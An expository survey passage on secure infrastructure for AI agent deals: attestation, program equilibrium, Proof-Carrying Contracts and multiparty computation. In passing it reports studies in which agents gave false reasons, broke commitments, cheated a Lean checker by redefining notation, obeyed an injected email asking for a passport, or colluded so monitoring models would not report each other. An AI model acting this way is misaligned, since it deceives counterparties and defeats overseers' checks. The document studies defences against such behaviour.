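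Checking the chip's signature for itself wouldn't help the agent, because any program that did the arithmetic would run on the operator's machine. The operator could also obtain a genuine signature from a TEE elsewhere and show it to an agent on an ordinary server.

The agent might still notice something wrong with its surroundings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the simulation only 10% of the time. The researchers then had a copy of the model criticise each step of the simulation as they built it, which raised the figure to 26%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 was harder to fool, and its figure rose from 2% to 7%. An operator could use the same method, testing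 a fake TEE on copies of the agent and revising it until they stopped objecting.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell what an agent believed about its surroundings. In its *Incident Report* on cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not say for certain when agents that had targeted real people understood that they were acting in the real world.

The principal is in a better position because it can check the attestation on its own computer. The supplier selling its gear-hardening process can take the same precautions as the manufacturer with its drawings, and send nothing until the check passes. The zone's program, including the code that runs the supplier's agent, therefore has to start without any secrets. After the check passes, the supplier sends it the encrypted description of the process along with the agent's instructions.

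*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a similar service for programs on Arm processors. A trusted outside party verifies that a program started with the expected code and configuration, and only then encrypts a secret for it.

With this order, the secret's safety no longer depends on whether the agent trusts the hardware. An agent fooled by a fake zone has no secret to leak. If the zone is genuine, the supplier can tell its agent that the check has passed and that it should answer the buyer's technical questions in full. The supplier has to send these instructions together with the secret, because an operator that could rewrite them might make the agent accept a low price.

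This leaves open whether agents follow such instructions more consistently than they respond to attestations. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested the opposite instruction, to keep something private. Its agents divided up work for a simulated team in which two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. Among seven openly available models, 71% of agents revealed this when their prompts didn't mention confidentiality. A general instruction to keep confidences reduced the figure to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%. Models may not follow an instruction to disclose everything as closely, but the result suggests that a supplier should spell out what its agent may say rather than leave the agent to infer it from a security report.

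Instructions to withhold information also led many agents to mislead. In the main version of the experiment, which used the general instruction, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague gave false or misleading reasons. A supplier that tells its agent to withhold part of the process should therefore also tell it to admit that it is doing so. Otherwise the agent may mislead the buyer's agent about what is missing.

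An agent that meets new counterparties all day can't wait for a person to check each one, but ordinary software can apply the principal's rules instead. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design for agents that log in to online services. The program that runs the agent reads each service's identity from the live connection. The model can request an action, but it cannot choose which service the resulting signature is valid for, and it has no access to the keys. Web browsers protect people who use passkeys from fake login pages in a similar way.

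Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such a check. When the proof of authorisation was invalid, Nemotron still asked to carry out the action in 52% of trials and Llama in 54%. A conventional program in front of the tool checked the proof and blocked all of these requests. The program makes the decision consistent but doesn't ensure that the signers are honest. It would have let through a false statement that an attacker had signed with stolen keys.

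## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

A check on each action protects a principal from its own agent's mistakes, but a deal also depends on what the other side's agent does. Suppose the manufacturer agrees to trade records of how its gears wear for the supplier's furnace settings. Both agents send their files at the same moment, and neither firm will know for months whether the file it received is genuine. Either agent could send a doctored file and keep its real data from a possible rival.

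The table shows what each firm gains, in thousands of pounds, with the manufacturer's gain first.

| | Supplier sends real data | Supplier sends doctored data |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer sends real data | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Manufacturer sends doctored data | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which sending real data is "cooperating" and sending doctored data is "defecting". The manufacturer gains more by defecting whether the supplier cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The supplier is in the same position, so both defect and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3 each by cooperating. These firms deal only once, so neither can punish the other later, as it could in a long relationship.

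In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both firms submit this program, each gains 3. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program defects, and the firm that switched gains at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

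A written contract works in much the same way, because neither party owes anything unless the other signs the same text. Exact matching is even stricter. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the two copies defect against each other, although the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Two firms that write their own software would never produce identical programs by accident, so they would have to agree on one text in advance and install every update at the same time.

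### Cooperation by proof

A program can instead look for a proof of what the other program will do. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) worked out this approach for programs with unlimited time. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

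Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. The result is surprising because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both searches for a proof should fail. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

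1. FairBot cooperates with its copy whenever it finds a proof of P. The proof system can read this from the code, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
2. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
3. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) stress in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the two programs don't need the same text, or even the same programming language. Unlike with an ordinary contract, two firms could cooperate without ever agreeing on a common document.

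Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a set length. A reversed version, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD finds a proof and defects if its limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, but it cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short.

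Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds generous. The same argument shows that two FairBots cooperate. How DUPOC and CUPOD act against each other was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the data swap, the firm that chose CUPOD would gain nothing.

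Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean. They derived the outcomes mathematically instead of running the programs. The programs try every possible proof up to the limit, so running them would take far too long. Smarter search would help, but proof is still realistic only for small programs.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

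Suppose ε is 0.05 and both firms submit this program. The first firm's program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates the second firm's program, which has the same 5% chance, and so on. The chain ends after 1/0.05 = 20 nested calls on average, counting the first. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both firms always gain 3.

A firm that always defects gains much less. Oesterheld's program cooperates with it 5% of the time by chance and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector gains 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces this to 1.04 but lengthens the average chain to 100 calls.

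Raising ε shortens the chain but can make occasional defection profitable. A firm that defects 1% of the time gains about 0.01 × 2 from taking 5 instead of 3, and loses about 0.01 × (1 − ε) × 3 because the other program copies its defections. The gain is larger than the loss if ε is above one third.

Oesterheld also proved that games between such programs correspond to repeated games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops this link further. Each nested simulation replaces an earlier round, and copying the other program resembles repeating an opponent's last move. Two programs that interact only once can therefore get some of the benefits of repeated interaction.

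With three players, each program simulates the two others with probability 0.95 each, so each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, which makes about 600 at the tenth level. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* presents programs that are sure to finish even with more than two players, and extends the method to players with private information. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based FairBots cooperate with each other.

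### The program shown and the program that runs

All of these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that acts. Schlegel and Sun note that program equilibrium runs into difficulty if a player can change its code after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but takes a different action. They prove that equilibria in which each player submits one definite program then lead only to the outcomes of the original game, so both firms in the data swap would defect.

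If both firms run their programs in TEEs, the programs can attest to each other, which rules out such a switch. The TEE must also control the real file, or the firm could send a different one by another route. Attestation makes exact matching simple to implement. A program cannot contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program, but it can get its own measurement from the chip and compare it with the other program's.

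Without a secure chip, each firm could publish a cryptographic commitment to its program and later supply a zkSNARK proving that this program, given the other firm's program as input, output the action taken. To prevent cheating rather than just expose it, the system that carries out the action, such as a program on a blockchain, must reject any action without a valid proof. A firm could in principle also keep its code secret and prove only that the committed program will cooperate with the other firm's, which is the only fact about the program that FairBot's decision depends on.

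### When the program is a language model

Attestation can identify a whole agent, but it doesn't make the agent predictable. Nobody can read a language model's weights as a set of rules. The model usually generates text partly at random, and its reply can depend on any detail of a long conversation. No practical method can prove that such a model will cooperate in every situation.

Simulating a model does not require understanding its weights, but running twenty nested negotiations between large models would take a lot of compute. Simulation also fails if the model can tell that it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real exchange. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that a test deters cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish it from the real interaction.

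They also used a simulation to study how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. Each of eight simple programs received an imperfect signal about which of the eight it faced. In one version, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs became more common. Programs that had to be certain needed a signal that removed all the uncertainty, while programs that needed to be only 50% sure began cooperating when it removed between 7% and 14%, depending on the type of signal.

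These percentages apply to eight known programs, and nobody can list every agent a firm might meet. Still, they suggest that agents may be able to cooperate without reading all of each other's code.

Even a perfectly transparent agent has a principal who can act outside the game. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who shuts an agent down before it can keep its promise. The manufacturer could also use a second agent to do what the first one promised not to do. A program that holds the payment or the file avoids both problems, but a court would still have to enforce a promise not to enter the supplier's market next year.

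### Experiments with readable programs and binding promises

A language model can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program that plays on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but a 12% error rate is high for an agent deciding whether to trust another agent's code.

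The researchers then had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write Python programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the data swap. Each program received its opponent's code as an input and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten generations. There were three kinds of agent: some maximised their score, some maximised it without deception or exploitation, and some had instructions to deceive where it helped. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

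The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, though they and the plain score-maximisers moderately exploited the cooperative agents. In a simulation of long-term competition, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

These results are limited evidence about cooperation in a single exchange. Each program played its opponent ten times, so it could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first generation and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler. An agent could also change its program after reading its opponent's previous one, so publishing a program committed it only briefly.

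*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises that players could not break. Six language models played four similar games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the unmodified games, the models defected throughout. The study then tested four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, reputations, mediators and contracts. Mediators and contracts worked best, while repetition became much less effective when partners changed.

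A mediator acts for any player that hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone can see. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it, and defect for a player who uses it alone. This is close to Tennenholtz's solution, in which both players choose the same program. A contract changes the payoffs. Without one, two cooperators in this version of the dilemma earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector keeps only 1, and each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

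The researchers' software enforced these arrangements, so the experiment shows how agents use binding promises but not how to make a promise binding. Promises that aren't enforced are much less reliable. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of agents made commitments that they were free to break. Groups of Llama agents broke 99% of them in one game and 10% in another. In a game about paying for a shared good, groups of GPT agents broke 97% in the first round and 5% in the tenth. Lower rates of broken commitments don't necessarily mean more cooperation, because an agent that says it will contribute nothing and then contributes nothing has kept its commitment.

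### Threats and the race to commit

A program can also bind its owner to a threat. Suppose the supplier in the data swap publishes a program that defects only 60% of the time if it can prove that the manufacturer's program will always cooperate, and always defects otherwise. The manufacturer's best reply is to cooperate every time, for an average gain of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. The supplier gains an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2.

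This is also a program equilibrium, as is any split that gives each firm at least the 1 it can secure by defecting. If the manufacturer had published a FairBot first, the supplier's best reply would have been to cooperate. Each firm therefore has a reason to commit before the other, perhaps before it has thought the deal through. If both publish greedy programs at the same time, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each firm gains 1.

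*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses this problem for smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain and that their creators can no longer control. The paper represents a game as a tree of possible moves. Deploying a contract cuts off branches by removing moves that its owner could otherwise have made.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a simple example. Bob has a coin, and he can keep it or give it to Alice. Alice can then do nothing or destroy everything that both of them own. Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin, because Alice would ruin herself by destroying everything. But if Alice first deploys a contract that commits her to destroying everything if Bob keeps the coin, he would lose more by keeping it than by giving it up. He gives it to her, and she never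 has to carry out the threat.

Bob could protect himself by first deploying a contract that prevents him from giving the coin away, so that a threat would gain Alice nothing. But if Alice moves first, she can use her contract to also threaten destruction if Bob deploys any such contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that moving first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy a contract that does nothing.

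Landis and Schwartzbach call such a move a Stackelberg attack, after the economist who modelled a market leader that commits before its rivals. They examined two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. One was immune to the attack, but in the other a seller could use a contract to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods it had received, and the buyer would lose its deposit.

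Designers can check simple deals for this weakness. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the outcome of games with two contracts in which all moves are visible. However, they prove that the general problem is computationally intractable, so a large market of agents that can all bind themselves may be impossible to check.

An agent could also make itself unable to read other agents' commitments and prove that it cannot read them. Nobody would gain by threatening it, because it would never know about the threat. But it could not respond to a FairBot's promise either, so this defence suits an agent that could lose more from extortion than it could gain from cooperation.

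### When cooperation harms everyone else

In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, though the police would prefer them to defect. Cooperation between firms can also harm the public. A shop's promise to match any lower price prevents rivals from winning its customers by cutting their own prices, even though the promise seems to benefit those customers. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make charging the monopoly price every seller's best strategy.

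Smart contracts could help buyers collude too. Blockchain users pay a fee to have their transactions included in the next block. Landis and Schwartzbach summarise a result from *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), in which one user deploys a contract that gets that user's transaction into the block for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit at the expense of whoever assembles the block.

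ARIA's thesis raises a broader version of this concern, that agents could use cryptography to collude against people. ARIA's planned safeguards include an oversight board for the Arena's rules, a register of incidents, and a delay before it publishes results, with a longer delay for vulnerabilities. These measures apply to ARIA's own programme and would not control what other people's agents do with its open-source tools.

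Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI models that are supposed to check each other's work, where cooperation means that neither model reports the other. Since more transparency led to more cooperation in their simulations, they suggest controlling how much such models can learn about each other. This conflicts with ARIA's hope that agents will read each other's code, but both goals can be met if trading partners have that access and a model and its overseer do not.

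Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that readable programs would also help regulators, who could inspect the same code the agents read. This inspection would not stop a cartel whose members used encryption and attestation to show their programs only to each other.

The theorem about undetectable changes suggests another remedy for collusion. A cartel is stable only if each member can tell whether the others are keeping to the agreement. If every agent's principal, or a regulator, could override the agent without its partners noticing, no agent could rely on another's promise to collude. But agents making honest deals could not rely on each other's promises either, so the override would have to exclude the actions that legitimate contracts depend on.

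## Contracts checked before every action: Proof-Carrying Contracts

Although no practical method can prove that a language model will keep every promise it makes, it can be easy to prove that a particular payment stays within a budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses this difference to make it safer to hire a stranger's agent. In its framework, PC2, the two parties sign a contract made of precise logical statements. The hired agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the contract's conditions will still hold. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after verifying the proof.

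The agent works inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock's software is open, and both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version is running, so it matters less who hosts it.

### From packet filters to contracts

The idea comes from operating systems. An application sometimes needs to run its own code inside the kernel, the core of the system, where a mistake could damage everything else on the machine. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network traffic the application wants. For safety, kernels usually interpreted such code, which was slow, or added safety checks to it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) instead required the code's author to supply a proof that the code was safe. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter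 at full speed.

Necula reported in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that these filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones written for a standard interpreter. The kernel doesn't need to know or trust whoever wrote the code. Tampering with the code either invalidates the proof or leaves the code safe. The programmer has to find the proof, which is the difficult part, and Necula and Lee called automating this one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* presented the method for software agents long before language models.

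Necula's proofs cover a whole program before it runs. PC2 needs a proof for only one action at a time, so the agent can change its plans as it goes and nobody has to analyse its model.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three conditions must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
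- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency charges a further 300 euros, which the family places in escrow with the Airlock. The Airlock also holds the passport, whose contents the agent never sees. The agency receives the fee when its agent proves that all three nights have confirmed bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without this proof, the family gets the fee back.

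No formula can capture whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert", a particular model with a fixed prompt, to rate hotels from photographs and reviews. Under the contract, its ratings count as true.

Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent first tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating on record, so the statement the agent has to prove is false, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks the expert for a rating, and the expert gives Belvedere a 5. Asking again produces the same 5, because the Airlock stores each rating and reuses it. The agent then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros.

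Next the agent downloads its email. In one message, someone claiming to be the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent treats this as an instruction, but the Airlock blocks the call because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock blocks both this call and the earlier one because neither has a valid proof, without using any detector for commissions or fake messages.

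The agent also claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the claim. The agent claims again once it has booked the other nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The Airlock then pays the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold a fee that the agency has earned.

### What each proof has to show

Each tool comes with a model, which describes everything that a call might do to the recorded state of affairs. A booking might succeed or fail, for instance, and the model has to include both. From this model and the contract's conditions, the Airlock works out the statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation:

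∀s [ (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) ⇒ ( ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)) ) ]

Here v is what the agent can see, s is a possible state before the call, and C(s) means that s meets the contract's conditions. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i could lead from s to s′, as either an intermediate or a final state. For every state that meets the conditions and fits what the agent can see, the model must cover the call, and every state the call could lead to must also meet the conditions. Without the coverage requirement, a call for which the model listed no outcomes would pass, because it would be trivially true that every outcome was acceptable.

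For a hotel booking, the obligation requires that the money already committed plus the new price be at most 2,000 euros and that the hotel's rating be at least 7. After the first night at Aurora, a second night at 500 euros brings the total to 1,400, which is within the limit. A third night at 500 would bring it to 1,900, which is still allowed, but a third at 700 would bring it to 2,100, so no valid proof exists for that booking.

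The Airlock has to write the obligation itself, or the agent could prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that cheated another Lean-based system by redefining its notation, which can turn the statement to be proved into "True". Their remedy is to build the statement directly in the language of Lean's checker, where an agent's notation has no effect. *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs, guards against similar tricks and against proofs that assume extra axioms. Its uses include a marketplace where smart contracts pay bounties for proofs of theorems.

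Circumstances can change while the agent is writing its proof. The Airlock runs a control routine between calls, and each request includes a limit on how many rounds of this routine may pass before the call starts. The proof must cover every change that the models allow during those rounds. If more rounds pass, the request expires.

### What the theorems promise

If the main theorem's assumptions hold, the contract's conditions stay true throughout its life, both during and between calls. This holds whether the agent is careful, hijacked or working for someone else. The proof goes step by step, showing that the contract starts only in a state that meets the conditions, that each approved call can lead only to other such states, and that the control routine keeps the conditions true between calls.

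That last task can require acting early. Suppose an agent has a budget of £1,000 for cloud computing jobs that cost £60 an hour and take half an hour to stop. Stopping them costs another £30, so the shutdown must begin by the time the bill reaches £970. If the control routine runs once an hour, it can leave the jobs running only if the bill is at most £910, because the bill will grow by £60 before the next check.

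A further theorem covers how a contract can end. The contract is void if the starting conditions fail, for example because the escrow never arrived. Otherwise it can end with payment after a proof that the goal was met, or with termination on agreed grounds such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by that deadline. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank will complete the transfer or that the agent will ever finish the job.

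These results rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| Sound checking: the checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage: each tool's model includes everything a call can do | A booking adds a charge that the model leaves out |
| Control: the Airlock starts the contract properly and maintains it between calls | The control routine waits too long and misses the deadline |
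| Execution integrity: the Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Someone changes the passport's recipient after the check |
| Fidelity: the records stay true of the world | A hotel gives away a room that the record lists as held |
| Adequacy: true records that meet the conditions give the protection the parties specified | The budget condition ignores charges that have yet to arrive |
| Isolation: the agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the payment password |

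None of the assumptions requires the agent to behave well, so the parties can examine the system once and then use it with any agent. They still have to trust the hotel, the payment provider and the machine that runs the Airlock.

### Keeping the records true

A hotel may charge a card hours after the booking call has ended. The paper's payment routine therefore records the full limit of each payment before it sends the instruction to the payment provider, and never deletes the entry. For every payment, this is meant to guarantee that

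amount charged ≤ limit the provider issued ≤ limit on record.

Across all payments, the total charged is at most the total on record, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. If the connection drops after a 500-euro instruction, the record already includes the 500 euros, so the agent cannot spend them twice. A retry uses the same reference number, so the provider won't issue a second payment.

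The left-hand inequality depends on the provider. If the provider let hotels exceed their limits by 10%, the 1,900 euros in the example could become 2,090 even though every proof was valid. The routine would have to include that margin in the amount it records.

Booking confirmations are harder to rely on because the hotel can still cancel after the Airlock has checked that a confirmation is authentic. For the Airlock to pay only for rooms that are still available, the hotel must agree to hold each room until a stated time, and the contract must require a check at payment that this time hasn't passed.

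Working all this out for every contract would be slow, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable "capability modules". Each module contains tools, their models and a proof that the records stay true under stated conditions. Contracts for a family's holiday and a manufacturer's order for gears could use the same payment module. Combining modules requires another check, because one module's tools might cause changes that another's model rules out. A hotel might charge for last night's room while the agent is booking tonight's, so the payment module has to allow for charges that arrive when it is idle.

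The parties also list the remaining conditions and who is responsible for each. For example, the provider might be responsible for its spending limits, the hotel for its rooms, and the Airlock's operator for the agent's isolation.

### An expert that can be fooled

A proof can show that Aurora's recorded rating is 8, but not that the hotel deserves it. A hotel could write its description to impress the model. Storing the ratings prevents the agent from repeating a question about the same evidence until it gets a better answer, but an agent that could choose the photographs might submit a new set each time. If the expert overrated a poor hotel in one attempt out of ten, an agent with ten independent attempts would get at least one inflated rating about 65% of the time.

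Ciliberto and colleagues suggest specifying which evidence the expert receives, limiting repeated requests, and testing the expert on borderline and misleading cases before signing. A family might also choose an expert that the agency cannot run privately, so that the agency cannot test its submissions in advance.

### Compared with rules, smart contracts and courts

Most existing safeguards of this kind apply fixed rules to each call. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a rule that limits each of the three nights to 600 euros protects the budget but rejects nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which are also within budget. They prove that no safe rule using the same models and information can permit a call whose obligation is false, so PC2 is as permissive as such a rule can be.

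The example makes rules look worse than they are, because a rule can easily add each new price to a running total. Several proofs in the travel session just tell Lean to compute the answer, which an ordinary program could also do. Proofs are more valuable when no program can answer the question in every case. For example, a contract might pay for software only if it sorts every possible list correctly. No rule can decide this for all programs, but a checker can verify a proof that a particular program sorts correctly.

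*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a rule-based system that tracks which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of its example rules blocks any message to an outsider that contains sensitive data and depends on untrusted text. This rule would stop the agent from sending the passport to the fake visa office. Taken literally, it could also stop the agent from sending the passport to the real consulate after reading the fake message, so the rule would need an exception. FORGE has the advantage of published tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, FORGE matched the security of an established method and let agents complete more of their tasks.

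A smart contract could hold the 300 euros and refund them after 30 days, and no single operator could switch it off. But it controls only what happens on its blockchain, so it cannot stop an agent from emailing a passport, and it needs an outside service to report whether a hotel has confirmed a room. The Airlock controls the email tool itself but depends on one host, who could delay the refund by turning the machine off. The two could be combined by putting the money in a smart contract with its own refund date.

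Smart contracts are also hard to correct once they are running. In *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues propose making the specification permanent instead of the program. The program could then change, as long as a proof showed that the new version met the specification. This would allow programming errors to be corrected, but not mistakes in the specification.

Legal contracts mostly work by making a breach expensive. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that an agent has no inherent reason to fear a penalty, and that compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a leaked passport. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) takes the legal approach further by proposing an internet standard that makes one party financially liable to another if an agent doesn't deliver, and extends this liability to subcontractors. Liability remains useful alongside PC2, because no proof can prevent a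 hotel from going bankrupt. A court can also consider what the parties evidently meant, whereas the Airlock applies the formulas exactly as written.

### Writing the right contract

The travel contract allows several bad outcomes because it leaves out important terms. Its formulas mention hotels, nights and prices, but not the city or the number of beds, so an agent could book single rooms in three different cities and still prove that it had reached the goal. The contract doesn't require good value either, so an agency that cannot use Belvedere could look for another hotel that pays commission, has a rating of 7 and costs most of the budget. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family recovers its 300 euros but might still owe 1,900 for the rooms, because the terms don't require free cancellation.

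Ciliberto and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They propose "formalizer" agents that would draft the conditions, explain them in plain language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that the parties would reject. Contracts could also start from templates that others have already reviewed.

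Mistakes are common even in specifications meant to serve as reference answers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents checked 161 such specifications written in Lean. The agents flagged 80 as buggy at least once, and 21 misstated the problem they were meant to describe. Some of the flags may be false alarms, but a contract between strangers would probably get less scrutiny than a published benchmark.

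Several methods try to catch these errors. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) has one model translate a specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. To test such methods, he assembled 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. Another approach generates many formal versions and chooses the most common, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that models often make the same mistake. It instead has a model write the specification separately in two differently structured languages, and accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

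These methods compare a formula with somebody's words, so they wouldn't detect the missing city if the family had never mentioned one. Searching for bad trips that satisfy the contract might reveal the omission, as long as the family saw the results before signing.

An incomplete contract can still prevent some harm. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), conditions that language models wrote for a large collection of Java programs caught one in eight real bugs. The travel contract would likewise protect the passport even if the family ended up in the wrong city.

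### Finding proofs, and the missing trials

An agent that cannot prove a call is safe cannot make it, even if the call is harmless. The agent can leave the proof to a separate program. Ciliberto and colleagues expect Lean's built-in tools to handle routine cases and AI provers to handle harder ones. But no general method can prove or disprove every statement a contract could contain, and a proof may arrive after its request has expired.

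A model that allows for too much also makes it impossible to prove that safe calls are safe. For example, if a hotel could add any charge, no one could prove that a booking would stay within 2,000 euros, so each booking in the contract includes a maximum charge.

The definitions and proofs are available in Lean 4, with their assumptions stated explicitly. The published code also documents an implementation of the Airlock.

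The paper reports no trials and gives no figures for running costs, how long agents take to find proofs, how often they complete their tasks or how much a contract costs to write. For a job that earns an agency 300 euros, drafting and checking the contract would have to be very cheap. Ciliberto and colleagues say a proper evaluation should compare the contracts' total cost with that of other safeguards and count completed tasks as well as violations, for the same reason that ARIA planned separate scores for utility and security.

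The theorems also cover only one agent under one contract. If the travel agency's agent hired a second agent to obtain the visa, the family's contract would not automatically bind the second agent. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper.

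## Computing on data that no party reveals: from a sugar-beet auction to AgentCrypt

An NDAI zone and an Airlock both put the two sides' secrets on one machine, so a flaw in that machine can expose both sides' secrets. Multiparty computation (MPC) spreads each secret over several machines, none of which can read it alone. Its first large practical use was an auction on 14 January 2008, in which Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. Talviste, of Cybernetica, an Estonian company that didn't run the auction, also counts it as the first.

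Danisco was Denmark's only sugar-beet processor. Several thousand farmers held contracts to deliver beet to it and rarely traded them. When the EU cut its support for beet, the contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow it most profitably. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes the national auction that followed.

It was hard to find an auctioneer. Bids reveal a farm's productivity and finances, and Danisco could have used them against farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. Even farmers' fear of this might have distorted their bids. But Danisco couldn't stay out of the auction, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive, and the parties would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and who would be liable for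 a leak.

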